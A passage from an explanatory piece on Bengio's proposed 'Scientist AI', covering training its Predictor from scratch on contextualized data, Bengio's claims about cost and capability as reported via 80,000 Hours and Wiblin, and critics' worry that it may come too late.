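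Scientist AI avoids this loss by keeping human models, but it has drawbacks of its own. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data, not built from an existing language model. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks a model will keep the two kinds of record apart because it has seen the distinction from the start of training. In principle, the new format keeps all the information a language model needs to predict the next word, and the paper argues that developers could use the same architectures, data and computing power as they do now, but nobody has yet shown this in practice. According to Wiblin, Bengio thinks the design need not cost more and might be more capable, while critics think the leading systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.
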